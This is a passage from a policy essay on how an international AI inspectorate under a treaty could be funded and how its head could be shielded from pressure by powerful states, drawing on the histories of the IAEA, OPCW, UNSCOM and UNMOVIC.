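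States will sometimes pay for monitoring before a treaty binds them, as they have for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization. The treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has never come into force, because several countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. The organization's preparatory commission built a worldwide sensor network anyway, with yearly contributions from the signatories of roughly $130 million in recent years. In 2001 the Bush administration, which opposed the treaty, stopped paying for preparations for on-site inspections but kept paying for the sensors. An AI agreement could likewise fund a chip registry and monitoring devices before any limits took effect, but a large contributor could pay for the parts it liked and refuse to fund the rest.

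### Frozen budgets and voluntary money

The largest Western contributors to the UN system have coordinated since the 1960s through an informal alliance, the Geneva Group. In the 1980s it began to insist on "zero real growth", which lets budgets rise only with inflation and has kept the IAEA's safeguards staff almost static. It later insisted on "zero nominal growth", which doesn't allow even for inflation. *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, written for The Korea Times by John Carlson and John Tilemann, a former chief of staff to two IAEA heads, describes this history.

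The IAEA asked for an increase of 3.8 percent a year for 2026 and 2027 to cover rising prices. Its members froze the budget instead, which cost the agency €51 million over the two years. The G-77 (2026), a group of developing countries that issues joint statements with China, described the second year's freeze as another cut of 3.8 percent. If the agency's estimate of price rises is right, its money will buy about 7 percent less in 2027 than in 2025.

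The agency makes up some of the shortfall with voluntary contributions, which are money or staff that states give beyond their assessed shares. For 2026 it wanted another €40.2 million to run its verification work and €11.1 million for capital spending on it. Regular contributions provide only €1 million for that capital spending, so voluntary donors would have to supply more than nine-tenths of it.

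The IAEA pays for inspections from its regular budget. This protects the inspectors' objectivity, because no government can pay for extra inspections of a rival or refuse to pay for inspections of a friend. Development work lacks this protection. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) says that improvements increasingly depend on outside support and lists 17 priorities for it, including better cameras and more efficient ways of inspecting enrichment plants. The European Commission and 23 countries, among them the United States, China and Russia, run support programmes.

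Carlson and Tilemann worry that voluntary funding gives donors disproportionate influence over the agency's priorities. The same could easily happen in an AI inspectorate, even if nobody interfered in an inspection. If Washington paid for tools that examine Chinese chips and nobody paid for tools that examine American ones, the inspectors would get better at inspecting China than at inspecting the United States.

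The IAEA is also exploring a fund through which private companies could support innovation as part of their social responsibility programmes. An AI inspectorate would have to be much more careful about such donations, since the most likely donors would be the companies it inspects.

Some donors attach political conditions. American spending bills regularly make voluntary money for the IAEA conditional on Israel being able to take part in its activities, as FMEP's *FINAL* notes. Jewish Insider's *2026 State Dept. funding bill leverages U.S. funding to combat antisemitism* (2026) reported a broader condition in Congress's final bill, which held back 10 percent of American contributions to any UN agency until the State Department confirmed that the agency was taking steps against anti-Israel bias. Both conditions make an agency's income depend on a dispute outside its technical work, though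 neither dictates what inspectors find.

### When the largest payers are late

In November 2025 Rafael Grossi told the IAEA's board that late payments had caused a serious cash-flow problem, according to the EU (2025), whose members had all paid. The following May, the EU (2026) said that IAEA members owed €124.2 million, after an unprecedented increase. That is about 28 percent of a year's assessed contributions, or more than three months' spending.

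In June 2026 Grossi warned that the IAEA could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half of the members had not paid, including some of the largest contributors, according to the EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). The United States and China together owe 45 percent of the budget. Carlson and Tilemann say both have increasingly paid late. They think the delays "amount to bullying behaviour" and could unduly influence the agency's priorities.

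The agency has proposed a larger reserve, and the EU (2026) supported raising it to a twelfth of the regular budget. That is about €37 million, enough for one month but less than a third of what members owed in May.

The OPCW's budget shortfall came later but affected its operations sooner. In November 2026 its new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that a quarter of the annual budget was missing. She told staff, without naming the United States, that the largest contributor had not paid in full. By October the United States had paid only 20 percent of the €17 million it owed for 2026, according to Greg Koblentz, a weapons expert quoted in The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*. If he was right, and the United States paid nothing more by late November, its unpaid dues made up about €13.6 million of the roughly €21 million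 shortfall.

The OPCW had already spent an €8 million reserve, and Dallafior said it would pause operational activities in December, including deployments to Syria, where inspectors have found large quantities of undeclared chemical weapons since the fall of Bashar al-Assad. Voluntary contributions pay for part of that work but evidently could not sustain it alone. These reports contain no evidence that Washington wanted to change the inspectors' findings, but the arrears still stopped inspectors from working in a country where the United States had long accused the government of hiding chemical weapons.

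The American government has used its dues more openly as leverage at the UN itself. Yeo (2026) told a US House committee that it paid nothing towards the UN's regular budget in 2025. By then it accounted for 95 percent of all arrears to that budget. An American official said in August 2026 that any payment would depend on continued reform, according to UNN's *The US paid off part of its debt to the UN*. The following month the United States paid $725 million, enough to remove the risk of losing its vote in the General Assembly in 2027, but still owed $1.312 billion.

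The UN takes away a member's vote once its arrears reach two years' contributions, and the IAEA has a similar rule. The penalty gave a rich country a reason to pay only enough of its debt to stay below that limit. Carlson and Tilemann believe the rule has so far prevented prolonged default at the IAEA, but an inspectorate can run out of cash long before two years have passed.

Large payers do have a real grievance. Schaefer (2026), a witness at the same hearing as Yeo, pointed out that the United States pays 22 percent of the UN's regular budget but has the same vote in the General Assembly as countries that pay less than $40,000. TASS's *UN needs to rebuild trust with major donors* reported that Grossi, then campaigning to become UN Secretary-General, said he did not find it "illogical" for a dissatisfied country to withhold money but insisted that paying was an obligation.

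Giving the largest payers more formal power might not solve the problem. MIRI's draft treaty would require the United States and China to agree on the budget, so either could legally deprive the inspectorate of funds without falling into arrears.

The UN's rules made its cash shortage worse by requiring it to return unspent money to members, which made it hard to build up cash. In June 2026 the General Assembly changed this rule for a four-year trial, according to Bloomberg's *UN, strapped for cash, warns time running out to make payments*. An AI inspectorate should be allowed to keep unspent money, at least until it has a reserve.

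### How Iraq paid for its own inspectors

The two commissions for Iraq had a source of money that no voluntary treaty could copy. In 1991 the Security Council decided that Iraq should bear the full cost of eliminating its banned weapons. It offered to let Iraq sell oil under UN control, partly to pay for the work, but Iraq refused the terms, so UNSCOM at first relied on advances from the UN and gifts from governments. In late 1992 the Council told governments to transfer Iraqi oil money frozen abroad to a UN account, which UNSCOM could also draw on.

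The funding became steadier in December 1996, when Iraq began selling oil under the UN's Oil-for-Food programme. The inspectors received 0.8 percent of the proceeds, or $40 million in a year when Iraq sold $5 billion worth of oil. No government had to approve a contribution each year, and Iraq could not withhold the inspectors' share without giving up the rest of its income, because the buyers paid into an account that the UN controlled.

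UNSCOM had steady funding but was not independent, because governments lent it experts, aircraft and the means to decode intercepted messages, and gained influence over it by doing so. UNMOVIC instead used the oil money to pay its own inspectors and buy its own equipment, so Blix could enforce his rule against taking instructions from governments without relying on those governments for salaries.

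Secure funding also had a drawback. UNMOVIC kept its New York office until 2007, more than four years after its inspectors left Iraq, and Iraq's new government objected to paying for it. If members cannot cut off an inspectorate's money, the treaty needs another way to close the inspectorate.

### A budget for an AI inspectorate

The earlier staffing estimates give two very different inspectorates for the same 100 sites. One has 120 inspectors who visit each site six times a year. The other has about 1,040, enough to keep two people at every site around the clock. The budgets below rest on these assumptions:

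- For every inspector there are two other employees, as at the IAEA.
- An employee on ordinary pay costs $150,000 a year. That is the $105,000 salary of a mid-grade OPCW inspector plus a guess of $45,000 for pension, insurance and allowances.
- An employee on competitive pay costs $545,000, made up of a $500,000 salary and the same $45,000.
- Travel, offices and services add 35 percent to what the staff would cost on ordinary pay. This follows the IAEA's division between staff and other spending.
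- Computing power and monitoring equipment cost $20 million a year, which is also a guess.

| Inspectors | Total staff | Everyone on ordinary pay | Competitive pay for a quarter of inspectors | Competitive pay for all inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 360 | $93 million | $105 million | $140 million |
| 1,040 | 3,120 | $652 million | $755 million | $1,063 million |

Paying competitive salaries to a quarter of inspectors is the most sensible of these options, since each four-person team needs only one member who could work at a frontier company. Inspectors who watch doors at night do not need to be paid $500,000.

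The IAEA's verification budget of €171.4 million is about $188 million at the exchange rate Deutsch used, or $216,000 for each of the roughly 870 people in the safeguards department in 2022. The AI budget on ordinary pay allows a similar amount, about $203,000 per person before computing and equipment, so it is probably roughly right. The smaller inspectorate would cost about half as much as the IAEA's verification work, and the larger one about three and a half times as much.

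The assumption about support staff matters most for the larger inspectorate. Resident inspectors need less planning and travel than visiting ones, so two support employees for each inspector may be too many. With one for every two inspectors, the cost of 1,040 inspectors would fall from $652 million to $336 million. The smaller inspectorate could not do the whole job, because it leaves out the resident model testers and the people who handle false alarms. The fuller estimate is about 1,000 staff, who would cost roughly $220 million, or $270 million if 120 specialists received competitive pay.

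These sums are small by the AI industry's standards. The $93 million version would cost less than one of Meta's reported $100 million signing bonuses. The chips for one 200,000-chip cluster cost $6 billion at $30,000 each, which would fund the 1,000-person inspectorate for 27 years. Anthropic and Accenture together expect to spend at least $400 million a year on evaluation, nearly twice that inspectorate's annual budget.

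Governments could also afford it, but they don't always pay what they can afford, as the OPCW's €17 million in unpaid contributions shows. If members shared the $220 million as they share the IAEA's budget, the United States and China would together owe about $99 million. If neither paid and everyone else paid on 1 January, the inspectorate would run out of money in July.

### Fees on companies and chips

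The industry could pay instead. The international funds that compensate victims of tanker oil spills are a precedent. Companies that receive large quantities of oil by sea in member states contribute directly to these funds, in proportion to the amount they receive. If an AI inspectorate collected $220 million from ten frontier developers, each would pay $22 million on average. The treaty should fix the fee in advance and pool the money, so that no company could reduce its bill by complaining about its inspectors.

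If developers paid the inspectorate directly, governments would still have a great deal of control. A government could exempt its companies from paying or forbid them to pay. In the United States, nuclear operators pay fees that cover nearly all of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget, but Congress decides how much the commission may spend. A fee on AI developers would likewise relieve taxpayers, but politicians might still control the inspectorate.

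A yearly fee on each declared chip would spread the cost more widely. Across four million H100s it would come to $55 a chip, less than 0.2 percent of the price. The owner of a 20,000-chip cluster would pay $1.1 million, which gives it little reason to hide chips to avoid the fee. If the treaty reduced the number of chips, however, the fee per chip would have to rise, because inspectors would still have to make sure that nobody was building more in secret.

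A tax on new chips would be easier to collect, because a few companies make and sell most of them, but it would be the least reliable source of money. Chip sales rise and fall, a treaty might restrict them, and a single government could order its largest chip company to stop paying.

### An endowment or payment in advance

An endowment would remove the need for yearly payments. If investments earned 4 percent a year after inflation, a fund of $5.5 billion could support the 1,000-person inspectorate indefinitely. That is slightly less than the price of the chips in the 200,000-chip cluster. Governments that delay paying a few million are unlikely to contribute billions, so companies would probably have to provide much of the capital. If they gave the money irrevocably, they would have no say over it afterwards.

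Any country that held the fund's money could freeze it, as governments froze Iraq's assets. Spreading the money among several countries would limit the damage. Members would also lose an ordinary means of correcting a wasteful or badly run inspectorate, so they would need the power to replace its managers and, by a large majority, to close it.

Payment in advance looks more achievable. Members could deposit two years' contributions when they joined and top up the deposit every year. With an annual budget of $220 million, deposits would total $440 million, of which the United States and China would supply about $198 million. If either stopped paying, inspections could continue while the other members negotiated or arranged to replace the money. A member that left the treaty would forfeit its deposit.

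The deposit would work best with a quicker penalty than losing a vote after two years. A member six months behind on payments might lose its right to nominate staff or propose changes to the rules. Cutting off its access to inspection reports would hurt more, but could make a suspicious government more likely to leave the treaty. The US Congress, which usually approves spending one year at a time, might balk at paying two years ahead. The United States could spread its first deposit over several budgets, but the inspectorate would be vulnerable until the last instalment arrived.

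## Whether the head of an inspectorate can resist powerful states

Governments can also put pressure on the head of an inspectorate. The head decides whom to hire, which sites to inspect and how to word a report, and other states may impose sanctions or go to war because of that wording. The heads of the older inspectorates have mostly resisted powerful states better than one might expect, but one lost his job after a quarrel with the United States, and others could not prevent a war.

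### Who chooses the head

Under Article VII of the IAEA's Statute, a 35-state Board of Governors appoints the Director General for four years, and the General Conference of all members must approve the choice. The Statute does not limit the number of terms. Sigvard Eklund ran the agency for 20 years and Hans Blix for 16, according to the IAEA's list of former heads. In 1991 the Philippines complained to the General Conference that every Director General so far had come from either the United States or Sweden.

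The head of the OPCW also serves a four-year term, but Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention allows only one renewal. The Security Council set no fixed term for the heads of UNSCOM and UNMOVIC. The four bodies also differ in how easily a hostile state can block a candidate.

| Body | Who chooses the head | What it takes to block a candidate |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | The board, by two-thirds in a secret ballot, then the General Conference | 12 of the 35 board members, if all vote |
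| OPCW | All members, on the recommendation of a 41-member Executive Council | 14 of the 41 council members |
| UNSCOM | The UN Secretary-General | Persuading the Secretary-General |
| UNMOVIC | The UN Secretary-General, with the Security Council's approval | One permanent member of the Council |

The IAEA's Statute and the Chemical Weapons Convention both forbid the head to take instructions from any government, and forbid governments to try to influence the head. Neither contains a procedure for dismissing the head. In 2002 OPCW members had to decide whether this omission meant they could not dismiss a Director-General or could do so as they pleased.

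### How the United States removed José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the OPCW's first Director-General. In May 2000 its members renewed his appointment by acclamation, a year early, for a term ending in May 2005. On 28 February 2002 the American representative criticised his management and asked him to resign, according to the ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232*, but Bustani stayed in office.

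In March the United States asked the Executive Council to call for his resignation. Seventeen states voted for the motion, five against, and 18 abstained. It failed because it needed 28 votes, two-thirds of all 41 members. The United States then called for a special session of the full membership, which dismissed him on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The full membership needs only two-thirds of those present and voting, and abstentions do not count, so the proposal passed with 87 percent of the votes cast, although fewer than half of the 98 states taking part supported it.

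American officials accused Bustani of poor financial management, secrecy and destroying staff morale. Bustani said that members had given in to political pressure and that the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions. The Guardian columnist George Monbiot argued that Washington was forcing him out. According to the encyclopedia article *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, Bustani wanted Iraq to join the convention, which would have let OPCW inspectors in and might have hindered the American push for war. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but the tribunal made no finding about Iraq or the alleged funding threat.

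Bustani had taken his case to the tribunal because it hears employment disputes for the OPCW and many other international organisations. The OPCW argued that his dismissal was a political decision, which no court could review. The judges replied that ending an international official's contract early is an administrative decision, even if the reasons are political. They called the stated grounds for dismissing him "extremely vague". They reasoned that if member states could dismiss a head whenever they liked, officials would be vulnerable to pressure and political change. Grave misconduct might exceptionally justify dismissal, but only after the head had defended himself before an independent and impartial body.

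In July 2003, almost 15 months after Bustani lost his job, the ILO Administrative Tribunal annulled his dismissal. It ordered the OPCW to pay him the rest of his salary, less any severance pay, and €50,000 in moral damages. He had asked for €1 million, which he intended to give to the OPCW's work in developing countries. He had not asked to return, and the OPCW already had another Director-General, so the ruling did not reverse the change the United States had wanted.

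### Butler's report and the bombing of Iraq

Critics accused Richard Butler, the head of UNSCOM, of being too close to Washington. In November 1998 President Bill Clinton called off air strikes on Iraq after it promised to cooperate fully with the inspectors. Whether the strikes went ahead therefore depended partly on Butler's next report, which he delivered on 15 December.

The report acknowledged that Iraq had cooperated with most inspections of sites already under monitoring. It also described missing documents and a blocked visit to a Baath Party office, and concluded that UNSCOM could not carry out its disarmament work. Butler withdrew his staff on American advice. The bombing began on 16 December, while the Security Council was still discussing the report.

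The Washington Post reported that American officials had helped shape Butler's report in conversations with him at the American mission to the UN. Butler insisted that the conclusions were his own. Russia, which thought he had exaggerated a few incidents, wanted him to resign. Iraq had obstructed inspectors, so the report may have been fair, but Butler could not prove that to governments that had not taken part in the conversations. He would have been in a stronger position if every Council member had received the report at the same time and none had discussed a draft with him.

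An AI inspectorate's head could face the same problem if a treaty let members attack each other's data centres, as MIRI's draft would.

### Blix and ElBaradei before the Iraq war

In the winter of 2002–03 the United States wanted the Security Council to authorise an invasion of Iraq, and a discovery of banned weapons by inspectors would have made its case much easier. Blix now ran UNMOVIC, and Mohamed ElBaradei ran the IAEA. Blix's memoir, *Disarming Iraq*, describes Vice President Dick Cheney warning him that the administration was ready to discredit the inspections. The Washington Post had already reported that Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, had the CIA examine Blix's record at the IAEA. The CIA apparently found little to criticise.

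Blix criticised both sides. In January he told the Council that Iraq did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament. In February he questioned the American interpretation of satellite pictures of a munitions depot. On 7 March he asked for months more to finish the work. The same day ElBaradei reported that documents about an alleged Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic, and that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong.

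The United States and Britain could not win enough support in the Security Council and invaded Iraq without a new resolution. American-led search teams later found no stockpiles of banned weapons. The two inspectors did not prevent the war, but because they spoke in open meetings, governments that opposed it could cite them.

Blix was 74 and had come out of retirement for the job, so Washington had little to offer him or take away. ElBaradei was 60, and his second term was due to end in 2005. In December 2004 the Washington Post reported that the United States had intercepted dozens of his phone calls with Iranian diplomats and was searching them for grounds to replace him. Officials told the Post that the calls contained no evidence of wrongdoing.

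In public, American officials argued that nobody should run an international agency for more than two terms, a principle favoured by the Geneva Group of large contributors. They also looked for another candidate but found none with enough support. In June 2005 the IAEA's board gave ElBaradei a third term, as reported in Scoop's *IAEA Board Re-Appoints Elbaradei to Third Term As Director-General*. Under the two-thirds rule, the United States needed only 11 other board members to block him, and its retreat suggests it did not have them.

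### What a leaked cable said about Yukiya Amano

The contest to succeed ElBaradei was closer. According to the IAEA, the board had two nominees when it first met on the appointment, Yukiya Amano of Japan and Abdul Samad Minty of South Africa. Amano won in July 2009, with mostly Western support, after earlier ballots failed to produce a two-thirds majority.

In October 2009, American diplomats in Vienna wrote in a cable that Yukiya Amano, the incoming head of the IAEA, was "solidly in the U.S. court" on every important strategic decision, including senior appointments and the handling of Iran. WikiLeaks published the cable late in 2010. A year later the IAEA released its most detailed account yet of Iran's suspected weapons research, and Iran cited the cable as proof of bias.

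The cable is good evidence of what American diplomats believed, or wanted Washington to believe, but weaker evidence of what Amano did, because the same diplomats reported him explaining that he had to appear independent to developing countries. His later record also counts against the idea that he followed American policy. After the Trump administration left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, Amano's agency kept reporting that Iran was within the deal's main limits until Iran began to exceed them in mid-2019. The board had already reappointed him by acclamation for a third term, according to Seokolo's *Statement by Chairman of IAEA Board of Governors*.

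The head of an AI inspectorate would have to talk to American and Chinese officials constantly, and officials on either side might describe those talks to their own capital in flattering terms. Blix's rule that governments could give information but receive none in return would not help much with this. A public register of the head's meetings with governments might help, since other members could at least see who had attended.

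### The inspectors who disagreed about Douma

Staff can also challenge the head of an inspectorate, and a powerful state may then take up their challenge. On 7 April 2018 an attack killed 43 people in Douma, a town near Damascus that Syrian government forces were besieging. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian targets a week later, committing themselves to an account of the attack before OPCW inspectors had entered the town.

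In March 2019 the OPCW's fact-finding team concluded there were reasonable grounds to believe someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. The team had no mandate to assign blame, but the position of two gas cylinders mattered because if they had fallen from an aircraft, the Syrian government was the obvious suspect.

Two months later an engineering assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector, leaked. He thought it more likely that somebody had placed the cylinders by hand. WikiLeaks then published an email in which a second inspector complained that editing had distorted the team's first draft. The Director-General, Fernando Arias of Spain, ordered an inquiry into the leaks. In February 2020 the inquiry found that both men had broken confidentiality rules and had lacked much of the evidence that the team gathered later. Arias stood by the report. The inquiry did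 not settle the engineering question, because it was about the leaks.

Russia, Syria's ally, took advantage of the dispute. It arranged for Henderson to address an informal meeting of Security Council members by video in January 2020. That October it invited Bustani, who had sided with the dissenters, to brief the Council, but other members voted to stop him from speaking.

In January 2023 a different OPCW team, which did have the power to assign blame, reported reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders. The team had commissioned new studies of the cylinders' impact and of how the gas spread. Its findings make Henderson's explanation considerably less likely, although Syria and Russia rejected them. Arias would have been in a stronger position in 2019 if he had published Henderson's assessment beside the main report and explained why it was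 rejected. Instead, readers learned of the disagreement from a leak, which made it look as if the OPCW had covered it up.

The Assad government fell in December 2024, and OPCW members restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).

### Grossi's reports and his campaign for another job

Iran's complaints against Rafael Grossi go back to a report on its nuclear programme that he gave the IAEA's board on 31 May 2025. The report listed questions Iran had not answered about undeclared material and sites. On 12 June the board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Israel attacked the next day. Iran said Grossi's report had provided the pretext. An operation of that size takes far longer than a day to prepare, so the board's vote cannot have caused it, but the vote made the attack easier to justify.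 Days later Grossi told CNN that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. An Iranian spokesman replied that Grossi had said this too late.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) describes how Grossi then tried to restore inspections. In September 2025 he and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how they would resume. On 20 November the board adopted a resolution commending his "professional, independent and impartial efforts" (IAEA, 2025), and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void the same day. In February 2026 Grossi attended two rounds of indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva to advise on verification. The second was on 26 February, and two days later the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

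None of these events is evidence that Grossi changed a finding to please Washington. But his run for UN Secretary-General has made him easier to attack. The Security Council recommends a candidate, and any of its five permanent members can veto the choice, so Grossi was seeking the votes of governments with strong interests in what he reported about Iran.

In the first informal poll on 30 July, he received seven votes of encouragement from the Council's 15 members, according to The National's *UN Security Council holds first secret straw poll* (2026). By the seventh poll he had nine, the minimum needed. One came from Panama, whose president said the vote recognised the IAEA's help in creating a cancer centre, as C5N's *Carrera por la Secretaría General de la ONU* reported. The agency routinely gives such help, but a head who is a candidate can hardly offer it without seeming to campaign.

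His support then declined. On 20 November he had eight votes for and six against, including three permanent members, according to Cyprus Mail's *Grynspan tops UN SG straw poll, two permanent members vote against* (2026). The ballots are secret, but Diario El Zonda's *Grossi sigue segundo en la ONU, con más rechazo de potencias* cited diplomats saying that the Trump administration backed him, and noted that Russia had criticised his work during the war in Ukraine. In the tenth poll he fell to seven for and eight against. As of 4 December the Council had not chosen anyone, according to Business Standard's *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline nears*, and his chances looked poor.

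The OPCW changed its head that year with much less trouble. Sabrina Dallafior, a Swiss diplomat, beat ten other candidates and won unanimous approval in November 2025, about eight months before the job became vacant, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz. She will serve until 2030. Russia accepted her even though it had lost its Executive Council seat in 2023 and, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, accuses Western countries of turning the OPCW into a political tool. No state can veto the OPCW's choice, so a country that expects to be outvoted has less reason to hold out. Her first trouble with a powerful state has been over unpaid American dues.

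### Safeguards against each kind of pressure

A head who cannot serve a second term does not need to please the governments that would vote on it. Ivonne Baki, another candidate for Secretary-General, proposed a single five-year term for that reason, according to Infokava's *UN Security Council fails for 10th time to pick Guterres successor*. The length of the term also matters. A single four-year term would have removed ElBaradei in 2001, before he could contradict claims about Iraq. For an AI inspectorate, seven years might be better than five, because the first two would go largely on hiring and training.

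A single term would not have saved Bustani. He was already in his last permitted term, so the United States could not threaten to block his renewal and sought his dismissal instead. The treaty would also have to limit dismissal to serious misconduct or incapacity. The tribunal's ruling suggests requiring written charges and a hearing before independent judges. The head should stay in office during the case unless the charges are grave, in which case a deputy should take over. The judges should be able to reinstate the head and should have to decide within perhaps 60 days, because a laboratory could complete thirteen five-week training runs in the time Bustani waited for a ruling.

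Dismissal should also need two-thirds of all members, with abstentions counting against it. That rule would have kept Bustani in his job, because many governments were unwilling to vote either for or against him. The same threshold is riskier for appointments, since it can leave the post empty. The treaty could make the deputy acting head automatically when that happens, and bar nationals of the two largest powers from serving as deputy.

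A technical board could protect the head from pressure over the findings themselves. The existing models are weak. The OPCW has a Scientific Advisory Board, but the Director-General appoints its members and it does not approve inspection reports. UNMOVIC had a College of Commissioners that advised Blix on his reports, but its members included serving government officials. An AI inspectorate could have a board of nine specialists, each from a different country, who would examine the evidence and vote on whether it supported the conclusion. The inspectorate would publish the vote and any dissent with the finding. A government that wanted different wording would then have to persuade five board members as well as the head. Henderson could also have taken his objections to such a board before he lost patience with his managers.

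The head should also promise not to seek another international or government post while in office or for three years afterwards, in return for a generous pension. This ban would have kept Grossi out of the UN race or made him resign first. The head could still privately hope for a company directorship or a ministry at home, so members might do well to choose someone near the end of a career, as Blix was.

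### If the two main payers are also the main states inspected

The United States and China would probably supply about 45 percent of an AI inspectorate's budget, as they do at the IAEA, and host most of the sites it inspected. When Bustani led the chemical weapons inspectorate, he quarrelled with one major funder, the United States, but his inspectors also visited many other countries. An AI inspectorate whose head quarrelled with both the United States and China could lose almost half its budget and much of its work.

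Under MIRI's draft treaty, these two governments would at first have to agree on every decision about the Director-General, so neither could dismiss the head alone. But either could block a second term, which would give a head nearing the end of the first reason to avoid offending either government. Limiting the head to a single term would remove that pressure, and neither power would lose anything by it, so it is among the safeguards most likely to survive negotiation.

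The ban on seeking other office would probably survive too, and it would matter more than it does at the IAEA. Each of the two governments can veto a candidate for UN Secretary-General, so a head who wanted that job would need to satisfy both.

Protection from dismissal is harder to preserve, even if both governments accept it in the treaty. In 1950 the Soviet Union refused to give Trygve Lie, the first UN Secretary-General, a second term, and the General Assembly extended his appointment without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union then refused to deal with him, and he announced his resignation two years later. A tribunal could restore a dismissed head of an AI inspectorate to office, but it could not make Beijing or Washington work with that person. MIRI's draft would also let either government veto the head's decisions, so neither would need to dismiss the head.

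The two governments might instead propose joint directors, one from each country. In 1961 the Soviet Union similarly wanted three people to run the UN. Joint directors would have trouble agreeing on any report that accused one of their governments, and the inspectorate might publish two contradictory accounts or none. A single head from a third country, with one deputy from each power, would let both governments see the work without letting either stop it.

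Requiring two-thirds of all members to dismiss the head would protect him or her from the United States and China only if other countries had votes. In a treaty with 60 members, the two would need 38 others. They could still leave the treaty or withhold money, though advance deposits would make a shortfall less urgent. They might also quietly agree that neither wanted an awkward finding, and other states would have no way of knowing.

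Publication is the best protection against pressure from powerful states, because a government cannot suppress a finding that is already public. The treaty could require the inspectorate to publish every verdict 14 days after the technical board's vote, without the council's approval and with only agreed categories of secrets removed. The United States and China would be more likely to accept this rule at the start, before either knew whose laboratory would receive the first adverse verdict.
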